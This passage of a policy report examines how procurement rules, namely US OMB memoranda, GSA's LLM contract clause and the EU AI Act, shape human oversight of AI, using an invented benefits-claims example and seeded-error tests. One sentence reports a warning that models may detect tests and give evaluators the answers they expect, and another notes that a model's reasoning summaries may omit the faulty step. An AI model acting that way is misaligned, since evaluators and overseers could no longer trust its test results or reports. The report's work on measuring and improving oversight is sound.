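# How procurement requirements shape human oversight of AI in organisations

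## What it means to buy human oversight of AI

Human oversight of an AI system consists of the arrangements that let people monitor the system, review its outputs, and correct, override or stop it. Governments and companies buy many of their AI systems from outside suppliers, so they have to ask for these arrangements through the usual means of procurement: purchasing rules, tender documents, questionnaires, contract clauses and audits. Procurement begins when an organisation decides it needs a system and ends when the last contract for that system expires.

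Buyers do not always get the oversight they wanted. Nominal oversight is a documented review step that seldom detects or corrects errors. Effective oversight detects and corrects a known share of the errors that matter, in time to prevent harm. An organisation can pay for nominal oversight for years without noticing, because its paperwork looks much like that of effective oversight. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that when buyers leave the details of oversight open, the supplier designs it and may deliver controls that are "technically present but practically unusable". Their argument is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it on a real purchase.

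### The parties

An invented example shows who is involved. A public agency, the buyer, pays sickness benefits and has hired a claims company, the main contractor, to process applications. The claims company licenses its AI from a model developer. Every working day the AI produces 1,200 recommendations to pay, reduce or refuse a claim, and three reviewers on the company's staff check them before the decisions go out. An outside auditor inspects the service from time to time. The decisions affect the claimants, who have signed none of the contracts.

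### Before, during or after the decision

Human oversight takes different forms depending on when a person can act. Someone may have to approve each decision before it takes effect. The system may instead act by default while a person watches and can step in. Or a person may review decisions after they have taken effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person who approves to a gate and the person who supervises to a switch. On an older scale of automation levels, a computer that acts only if a human approves is one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think these adjacent levels differ in kind. If the reviewer goes home ill at noon, the afternoon's decisions wait when they need approval, but all go through when the reviewer can only veto them.

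Reviewing a decision after it has taken effect mostly protects people subject to later decisions, because the review can lead the organisation to retrain the system or change its settings. Baum and Laux point out that a review can take place some time after the system decides and still come before the decision takes effect. For example, if an organisation holds a day's decisions until someone has checked the batch, the reviewer can still act before they affect anyone.

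They also do not count mere approval as oversight. On their account, someone who clicks "approve" on every case without exercising judgement is part of the process and does not oversee it. Abbasi and colleagues use the word more broadly and count a required confirmation as one kind of oversight control. Whichever definition a buyer prefers, a clause that makes approval compulsory does not ensure that the person approving exercises judgement.

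An organisation may well need several forms of human oversight at once, with different people responsible for each. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

### What reviewers need

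*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee AI effectively. They must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation and the remedy (epistemic access), control their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). A buyer can write contract terms about the working conditions on which all four depend, though it can hardly write in good intentions themselves.

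Reviewers need the evidence behind a case as well as the AI's recommendation. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers also have to notice the relevant sign and read it correctly, which is harder when signs arrive late or are spread across several systems. This depends partly on competence. A reviewer of sickness claims has to understand both the claims and the ways this particular system goes wrong. Training that includes real system errors can help people recognise such errors later, and may also weaken automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong.

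Time is easier to put into numbers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published a self-assessment list for them, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that people on oversight duty do no other work at the same time. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure can remove a reviewer's power altogether, for example when the reviewer has only a split second to override an output.

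Human overseers also need the authority to disagree with the system, which an organisation can grant formally but take away in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal power to change the category. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, and the advisers also lacked sufficient time, training and guidance.

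The Polish case shows why authority is of little use to people who are penalised for using it. The EDPS checklist includes a formal right to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. Even mild penalties can discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they could not explain the change well, although the same duty might make them more attentive. A buyer who requires a written reason for every override therefore gets a good record but possibly fewer overrides. Also requiring reasons for a sample of acceptances would at least make the effort of accepting and overriding more equal.

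### One demand written three ways

Suppose the agency in the claims example wants a person to review the AI's recommendations. It can write this as a capability requirement (the product must have a feature), a process requirement (an organisation must perform a step) or an outcome requirement (someone must achieve a measured result). The wording and numbers below are invented.

| Kind of requirement | The demand for human review | What would satisfy it |
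|---|---|---|
| Capability | The software shall let a reviewer change or reject any recommendation before the decision goes out, and shall log the recommendation and the final decision. | A demonstration of the button and the log |
| Process | A trained reviewer shall examine every recommendation before the decision goes out. | Training records and a log entry for each case |
| Outcome | Each month the buyer shall plant 50 wrong recommendations among ordinary cases, and reviewers shall catch at least 45 before the decisions go out. | The test result |

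The test in the last row is a seeded-error test, in which someone plants known errors among ordinary cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. Only the outcome requirement gives the buyer the "known share" of errors caught that effective oversight calls for. A supplier could meet the other two requirements with reviewers who approve everything. The other two are still needed, though, because reviewers cannot correct a planted error without a way to reject it.

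The distinction resembles the one Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) draw between checklists and empirical tests in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist can establish that a stop button exists or that an overseer has had training. An empirical test measures whether overseers find the faulty outputs when they use the system. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests take time and people who know how to run studies, that the results may not carry over to another setting, and that an update to the system can make them outdated. For some errors, such as unfairness, people may not even agree on the right answer.

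Capability, process and outcome requirements are easy to confuse. The EDPS checklist includes accessible override buttons (a capability), mandatory training (a process) and performance indicators such as an error detection rate. The last item requires only that the organisation has defined such indicators, so an organisation could tick it even if its reviewers caught almost no errors. It becomes an outcome requirement when somebody sets a figure that the reviewers have to reach. The choice of indicator also matters, because a reviewer who rejected cases at random could score well on the checklist's other suggested indicator, override frequency, or override rate (the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change or reject).

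### A purchase from planning to renewal

Published accounts divide a purchase into slightly different stages. Abbasi and colleagues list six, from needs assessment to operational monitoring. The engineering association IEEE, in *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, also lists six for its procurement standard, IEEE 3119, and separates evaluating the vendor from evaluating the product. Neither list has a separate stage for renewal, though a buyer can regain some bargaining power then.

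During planning, the buyer chooses which decisions the AI will affect and where a person must stay involved. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to assemble staff from several specialities and judge whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. In these uses, the AI's output is the principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, access to benefits or safety. EU law has a comparable category, high-risk AI, and both labels bring stricter duties. The buyer should also budget for reviewers' time during planning, because a contract clause added later will not provide hours that nobody has budgeted.

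The buyer next issues a solicitation, often a request for proposals, to tell vendors what it wants. Abbasi and colleagues recommend specifying which decisions need a person's confirmation, how staff can override or suspend the system, where they should send uncertain cases, and who holds which controls. This approach depends on the buyer having room to set such requirements. For an off-the-shelf product, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for procurement teams, suggests comparing the vendor's standard terms with the buyer's requirements to find the gaps.

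Before choosing a supplier, the buyer may send out a vendor questionnaire, a standard set of questions that it can reuse before renewal. San José requires vendors of high-risk systems to complete a fact sheet on matters such as test data, performance and updates. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) argues that US states should require a similar document that covers human oversight mechanisms. A supplier's signed answers amount to an attestation, a statement that it meets a requirement, with or without supporting evidence. The buyer can also ask for evidence, such as results from earlier tests with reviewers.

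Buyers score bids to rank them. Some requirements are mandatory, so a bid fails if, for example, it lacks an override function. Others earn points for quality, such as how clearly the system presents its reasons. OMB encourages agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. If the AI is right every time in a demonstration, the buyer learns nothing about oversight. The buyer would learn more by asking to see the system make mistakes while the buyer's own staff are using it.

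The contract makes the supplier's promises binding. It can give the buyer access to logs, require notice of model updates and set the tests the service must pass. It can also contain a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its own suppliers. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. They put 5.3 per cent under transparency, which includes audit rights, and about 2.4 per cent under fairness and accountability; 77 per cent were boilerplate. They warn that buyers have little chance to negotiate such terms after signing. In a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, the contracts lasted seven years on average.

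Acceptance is the check before the system goes live. Abbasi and colleagues recommend trying out realistic scenarios with representative users, and a buyer could run its first seeded-error test at this stage, while it can still refuse the system. Monitoring continues these checks once the system is in daily use. The EDPS checklist suggests regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, auditing a fixed sample of decision logs (for example, 10 per cent), and occasionally testing how operators decide without the system's help. It also recommends reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete.

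At renewal the buyer can ask for all of this again. Kim and Kesari's rule is "no test, no renewal". They also favour shorter contracts, because the threat of non-renewal is weaker once the agency's data and know-how have moved into the vendor's platform.

### How the duty falls between the parties

Each party can reasonably believe that someone else is overseeing the AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Langer and colleagues reprint, provides for oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to carry out. A provider can therefore name a safeguard that depends entirely on the deployer. Something similar happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The EDPS reports that the system's providers relied on oncologists to catch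 its errors, while many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

A main contractor between the buyer and the developer lengthens the chain. It may promise the buyer complete logs and then find that its licence from the developer gives it no right to them. Flow-down terms are meant to close such gaps. Responsibility can also become unclear within the buyer's organisation. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, performance monitoring is often the job of the IT team or the department that wanted the system, and sometimes of procurement. Naming more people does not necessarily solve this. In a planning exercise, Gaube and colleagues mapped the roles in a hiring system and saw a risk that responsibility would blur between its two designated overseers. They did not observe an actual failure, but such an exercise is an inexpensive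 way to find the problem.

Some buyers never negotiated their terms. More than four-fifths of the contracts in the larger set that Kim and Kesari describe came through one cooperative scheme, in which a lead state negotiates a contract and other governments adopt it. If the lead state forgot to ask who reviews the outputs, the governments that adopt the contract inherit the omission. An auditor may also miss it if the buyer has asked only for a check against the contract's terms. The remaining safeguard is an appeal by the claimant, which depends on the organisation offering one and the claimant suspecting that something went wrong. The EDPS points out that people do not always know that an automated system played a part in their case.

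Sometimes the buyer does not know that a contractor is using AI. OMB's memorandum does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally, when the contract neither directs nor requires it. OMB does tell agencies to consider whether a solicitation should require vendors to disclose their use of AI. If an agency doesn't ask for disclosure, a contractor could give its caseworkers an AI tool, and the agency might never learn that there was AI use to oversee.

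## US federal purchasing rules

In the US federal government, human oversight requirements apply first to agencies and bind suppliers only when written into their contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the requirements for agencies in memoranda that they must follow. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts that other agencies can order from, writes standard clauses for suppliers. Since October 2026, one of these clauses has covered large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and many newer office tools.

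### Two memoranda

OMB issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for agencies whose AI can seriously affect people. The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies to carry those practices into their contracts.

Suppose the agency in the claims example is a federal one, and its contract calls for the AI. M-25-21 covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf, so the agency must make sure that the people checking the recommendations are trained to do so. But those people work for the claims company, so the agency can require the training only through the contract. Under M-25-22, the contract "must ensure compliance" with the minimum practices. OMB left the wording to the agencies and asked GSA to build an online repository for sharing standard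 clauses. If the company had started using AI on its own initiative, M-25-22 would not apply, although M-25-21 still might.

M-25-22 applies to contracts whose solicitations were issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. It also applies when an agency uses an option to renew or extend an older contract after that date. Until it is renewed or extended this way, an older contract can continue without any of these terms, even though the agency's own duties under M-25-21 cover AI that was already in use.

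### Which uses count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, the minimum practices apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding applications for critical federal benefits and determining whether someone remains eligible. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must document this in writing for the agency's chief AI officer.

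OMB's definition of high-impact AI refers to "a principal basis" for a decision in M-25-21, but to "the primary basis" in a footnote to M-25-22. A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a purchasing team that works from the footnote might decide that the human reviewer's judgement is the primary basis and that the AI is therefore not high-impact. Since M-25-22 takes its definition from M-25-21, "a principal basis" should prevail.

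Vought states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer does not in itself take a system out of that category. He also accepts that AI can form part of a decision process in one of the listed areas without being a principal basis for the decision. This gives agencies a reason to describe their reviewers as the real decision-makers. A very low override rate would make that description hard to believe but would not disprove it, because the AI might be right most of the time. A seeded-error test would be better evidence, since reviewers who approve the planted errors are not deciding much for themselves.

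### Training, oversight and appeal

Vought sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, a way to seek review or appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Three of these practices directly affect the people who check AI outputs or hear complaints about those outputs.

M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI". The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, which is more demanding than a general course on AI. The most promising requirement is "assessment", which an agency could read as a test of whether operators catch deliberately planted errors. But an agency could also read it as a short quiz at the end of an online module, and M-25-21 sets no pass mark for either.

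M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" but does not define "suitable". In the claims example, three reviewers share 1,200 recommendations a day, which leaves each of them 72 seconds per case in an eight-hour shift without breaks. The agency could document this arrangement as human oversight, and an inspector could not tell from M-25-21 whether 72 seconds is enough.

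Agencies must also provide a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, where practicable and consistent with their existing practices. Vought allows for cases in which human approval would come too late, such as when an automated safety mechanism has to act at once. The agency must then find another suitable form of oversight.

Finally, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". Agencies may extend an existing appeals process. None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell claimants that it used AI in their case, and M-25-21 gives the public no enforceable rights. Appeals can still help an agency judge its reviewers, because every successful appeal against a wrong decision points to an error that somebody let through. But counting successful appeals will underestimate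 the number of errors, because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

The other practices mostly concern the AI itself. Before deployment, agencies must test it in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If they cannot see the code or the model, they can query the service and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Someone in the agency who took no part in development must comment on the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency could test its reviewers together with the AI before deployment, but the testing practice does not require this.

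### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the minimum practices. M-25-21 requires agencies to safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. In effect, an agency with only nominal oversight could meet the deadline as long as its records were in order.

An agency can also keep a system running without all seven minimum practices by concluding that the system is not high-impact or by running it as a pilot. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

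The remaining route is a waiver, which the chief AI officer can grant from a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would make people's safety or rights less secure overall, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is easier to interpret too broadly. An agency with a large backlog of claims might argue that properly reviewing each recommendation would halt its work. However, the chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year.

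OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually. Under M-25-21, each agency must also publish a summary and justification of every waiver and of every finding that a listed use is not high-impact, or state that it has none. The memorandum does not require a government-wide total, so anyone who wants one must compile it from each agency's disclosures. Such a total would reveal little about the reviewers, since an agency might report no waivers because its oversight works well or because it interpreted what counts as suitable too generously.

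### What agencies must put in their contracts

M-25-22 has firmer requirements for testing than for human oversight. OMB requires contract terms that let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter. The agency must use data it has defined itself for its independent evaluations. These data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system handles in use. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must supervise the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

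These terms make it harder for a vendor to tune its system to the test. They could also help with oversight, although OMB does not suggest this use. An agency that has a set of claims with known answers could reuse the ones the AI gets wrong in a seeded-error test of its reviewers. Most of the cost of such a test is in establishing the right answers, which the agency would already have paid for.

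OMB encourages, but does not require, contract terms about what the vendor must achieve. Agencies may require a new version of an AI system to meet performance standards before it goes live, require the vendor to return to the previous version if the new one fails, and tie payment to performance. M-25-22 strongly encourages "performance-based techniques", in which the buyer describes the results it wants and how it will measure them. One such technique is a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how the agency will check a contractor's work. The plan could set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

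For uses likely to be high-impact, the agency must also tell vendors what documentation it will need, such as descriptions detailed enough to complete the impact assessment. A later OMB memorandum, M-26-04, adds a list for LLMs: an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card describing the product, guidance for users, and a way for them to send feedback. These documents can help a reviewer learn where a model tends to fail, but they don't cover how the agency's own reviewers perform.

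### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA's clause, number 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation, first appeared publicly on 6 March 2026 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and applied to AI of every kind. After criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the two versions. The June draft applied only where an LLM processed government data, but it extended coverage from the agency's Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, to all GSA-administered contracts.

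GSA issued the final text of the clause around the start of October as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its regulation before formal rulemaking. The deviation took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (K. Sophie Will, 2026), the agency made its changes after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. A formal rulemaking with another round of comments is still to come, so the text could change again.

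GSA's final AI contract clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause does not apply when the contractor uses the LLM only in its own internal systems, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A company that processes claims for an agency could argue that this exception covers it if only its own caseworkers use the model and the agency receives only finished decisions. Will notes that a contracting officer can still identify such a tool and bring it under the clause, but only if the officer knows about it. The clause would not cover a claims system built on an older kind of statistical model. Where the clause does not apply, the agency would still have its duties under M-25-21, but it would have to write its own contract terms to meet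 them.

### What paragraph (e)(3) asked for

In paragraph (e)(3) of the March draft, GSA required the contractor to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned in steps, retrieved documents or acted as an agent also had to summarise the steps between input and output and show them in the output, in an audit trail or, where applicable, on the user's screen.

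GSA required the record to include, at a minimum, a summary of the processing steps and decision points, any routing decisions with the reasons for them, and an account of how the system retrieved its information, with direct links and the relevant excerpts. Some products route easy questions to a cheap model and harder ones to a stronger model, and the user may not know which one answered.

In the claims example, the record might show that the system retrieved a doctor's certificate, read an end date of 3 May and recommended stopping payment from that day. With a link to the certificate, a reviewer could see within seconds that the date was 31 May. The retrieval record is probably the most useful part of (e)(3), because the reviewer can check it against a source outside the system.

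A summary of the model's reasoning is less reliable because the system writes it and may leave out the step that went wrong. At GSA's public listening session in July, a commenter warned that summaries alone could give "a false sense of security" and said that access to the full reasoning would be better, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. But someone with 72 seconds per case will not read several pages of reasoning, though an auditor investigating a single wrong decision might.

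GSA asked the contractor only for "a means" of oversight, and the government had to carry out the oversight itself. This division of work is sensible when federal staff review the outputs themselves. But neither the paragraph nor M-25-21 specifies who should read the summaries, how long they have or how many errors they should find, so an agency can buy a complete audit trail that nobody reads.

Pullin and colleagues found that the June draft kept the oversight requirement after the first round of revision. Paragraphs (f)(4) and (f)(6) still included the duty to summarise reasoning and keep an auditable record. It is less certain whether the October clause keeps the requirement. Will's description of the changes covers the scope, the flow-down terms, the government's tests and the contractor's liability, but does not mention the oversight paragraphs. An agency that wants summaries and source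 links should check for them in its contract and, if they are missing, add them to the order.

One term in the final clause could help reviewers indirectly. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to answer factual questions accurately, and the clause includes a duty to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Reviewers with little time could start with the cases the system marks as doubtful, but they would still miss the errors it does not mark.

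Reviewers also need to know when the system has changed. In the March draft, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government compare a major new model with the old one for 30 days. Under the final clause, according to Will, contractors have seven calendar days to report a material change that makes outputs notably more biased or less truthful, or weakens the safeguards. Because the notice can arrive after the change, at 1,200 recommendations a day the claims reviewers might check several thousand outputs from the worse system before anyone tells them.

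### Disclosure, and the attestations offered instead

Many federal contractors resell or adapt another company's model, so they can pass on only the information that the developer's service gives them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members could not "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure" that GSA wanted. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that firms providing services based on ordinary commercial LLMs would probably be unable to comply with the clause.

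The June draft tried to solve this by defining separate roles for the companies that develop, host, adapt and deliver a model, and giving each role its own flow-down clause. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that these duties would reach companies with no part in the main contract. Pullin and colleagues added that some of those companies might not know they were supporting a federal contract. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a contractor that downloads one often has no agreement with its publisher to which it could add a flow-down term. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the obligations for open-weight developers unworkable.

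The objection is strong where a developer keeps its model's reasoning hidden, because a small reseller cannot make a large developer reveal it. The objection is much weaker for the other records in (e)(3). The contractor often builds the document retrieval itself and can log which certificate the system opened. A contractor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can also record the text the model generates before its answer. Contractors choose which model to offer, so a buyer that insists on good records gives them a reason to choose a model that provides them.

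In the final clause, GSA dropped the four roles. The flow-down now covers subcontractors that handle government data and perform certain AI tasks, such as design, deployment or monitoring. This is close to what Nvidia had asked for. Its head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reports. The flow-down would usually still cover a developer that hosts its own model for a contractor, because the developer receives the government's prompts, but it would not cover a publisher that only offers its model for download.

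The main contractor remains responsible but can show compliance more easily. According to Wiley's alert, it must use "best efforts" to carry out due diligence on its subcontractors, and it demonstrates compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractor attestations and records of that due diligence. It must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

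For some promises, such as not using government data for training, an attestation may be the best evidence a contractor can realistically get. For oversight features, it is a poor substitute for a test, which the buyer could run directly. Suppose the model developer signs a statement that its service keeps an auditable record of each recommendation. The claims company files the statement, perhaps with a SOC 2 report (an outside auditor's report on the developer's controls), and the agency accepts both, although nobody has tried to trace a wrong decision through the record. The agency could test this in an afternoon by submitting an invented claim with two contradictory medical certificates and asking the company to show which one the system relied on.

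GSA also relaxed contractors' documentation duties. Under the March draft, contractors already had to provide mainly existing commercial documents, including whatever the agency needed for its impact assessment under M-25-21. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). A developer may well regard the details of how its model reaches decisions as a trade secret, even though an agency would want them after a serious error.

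### The government's own tests

GSA kept the government's right to test the system. The March draft allowed the government to run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks, and required the contractor to provide the tools and interfaces. In the final clause, as Will quotes it, the government may run "automated assessments of the LLM" to check whether the outputs are truthful, safe and free of bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may add other criteria. It can also suspend use of the LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor resolved the performance problems.

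Contractors objected to tests they could not see. Commenters at the July session told GSA that its demand for unbiased AI lacked objective benchmarks and clear procedures, and that companies could face penalties over commercial models they had not developed. After the final text appeared, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The objection to vague criteria seems right, but the one to secrecy is weaker, because a benchmark that vendors can see in advance soon measures how well they prepared for it. The government could publish what it is testing for and keep the individual test cases secret.

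Keeping tests secret may not be enough with current models. According to Alston & Bird, another commenter at the session warned that models may detect a test and give the answers evaluators expect. The best protection is to make test cases look like ordinary work, as a seeded-error test also requires.

The greater limitation for human oversight is that these automated assessments of the LLM can show that it misreads one certificate in fifty, but not whether a reviewer notices. When the reviewers are federal employees, the agency can plant test cases in their queue without asking the contractor. In the claims example, the reviewers work for the contractor, and the right to assess the LLM does not obviously extend to testing the contractor's staff. The agency would need a separate contract term for that.

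### Capability, process or outcome

The table sorts the main terms by what they demand.

| Term | Kind of requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic training and assessment of operators (M-25-21) | Process | The score that operators must reach |
| "Suitable" human oversight (M-25-21) | Process | Workload, time per case and share of errors caught |
| A fail-safe where practicable (M-25-21) | Capability | Who uses it and when |
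| Timely human review and appeal (M-25-21) | Process | Whether people know that AI was involved |
| Agency tests on data hidden from the vendor (M-25-22) | Process | The score that the system must reach |
| Performance standards for new versions (M-25-22) | Outcome, but optional | The standard itself, and whether it includes reviewers |
| A means of oversight, with summaries and sources (GSA's March and June drafts) | Capability | Whether anyone reads them |
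| Subcontractor attestations (final GSA clause) | Process | Whether the feature works |
| Automated assessments by the government (final GSA clause) | A right to measure, with no required result | The pass mark, and how reviewers perform |

The only provision on outcomes is optional, and OMB wrote it with the vendor's system in mind. An agency can therefore comply with all the rules without ever finding out how many errors its reviewers catch. OMB and GSA understandably did not set a single catch rate for every agency, because a missed error in a translation does less harm than one in a decision on disability benefits. But they could have required each agency to set a target rate for its own reviewers and report the result.

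### Who may limit the use of a model

The March draft also addressed the limits that suppliers place on their customers. In paragraph (d)(2), GSA claimed an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system was not to refuse requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, although GSA said suppliers would not have to retrain their models. The clause also overrode any conflicting commercial terms.

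A supplier's terms of use can require human oversight. For example, a developer might require customers to have a person review a case before its model refuses a benefit. Under the March wording, a federal agency could have ignored that condition as long as its use of the model was lawful.

GSA dropped both provisions in June. Pullin and colleagues report that the new licence was limited to the contract's purposes and scope and to the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's alert. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that the final text was better balanced but still left officials some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

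When the March draft appeared, the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over almost the same wording. The Pentagon had reportedly given the company an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*), and all federal agencies were then ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

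The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A military buyer has reason to worry about a supplier that could change how a product behaves while it is in use. Part of Anthropic's case was a free speech claim that the government was punishing it for what it had said. The condition on weapons was also a demand for human oversight, since an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. The supplier wanted the contract to guarantee human control and the buyer would not agree, which reversed their usual positions in procurement.

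Courts have so far reached different results on two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed both decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

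Both OMB memoranda exclude AI used in national security systems, so neither would settle such a dispute if the model were part of one. Vought refers agencies to other policies for these systems, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The department can change that directive on its own, but it would need the supplier's agreement to remove a limit written into the contract.

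## Purchasing rules in the EU, Canada, the UK, Australia and US states

The EU's AI Act places human oversight duties directly on companies, including those that never sell to a government, whereas the US federal memoranda apply to suppliers only through contracts. Canada regulates its own departments and uses a scoring tool to determine when a person must make the final decision. The UK and Australia rely more on guidance, and California is developing a certification for AI vendors.

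### Design and staffing under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

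Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to staff with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* treats this as a step beyond the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires human participation to be meaningful. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

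This division makes sense because the developer controls the software and the agency controls the staff. But oversight can fail even when both meet their duties. In the claims example, the developer might supply a clear manual and a button for rejecting recommendations, and the claims company might train its three reviewers and write their authority into their job descriptions, but the reviewers would still have 72 seconds per case. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no maximum workload. An inspector could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, which seems the better reading, but the company could reply that the Act gives no figure.

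The parties may also disagree about which of them is the deployer. The Act defines a deployer as whoever uses the system under its own authority. The deployer is probably the claims company, since its staff operate the system, although the agency remains responsible for the benefit. The contract should therefore state which of them will provide the staff for oversight.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Where it applies, both reviewers may well make the same mistake if the photograph is poor.

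Article 14 is mainly a capability requirement, and Article 26 is mainly a process requirement. Companies that breach either can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its public bodies. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

### New application dates

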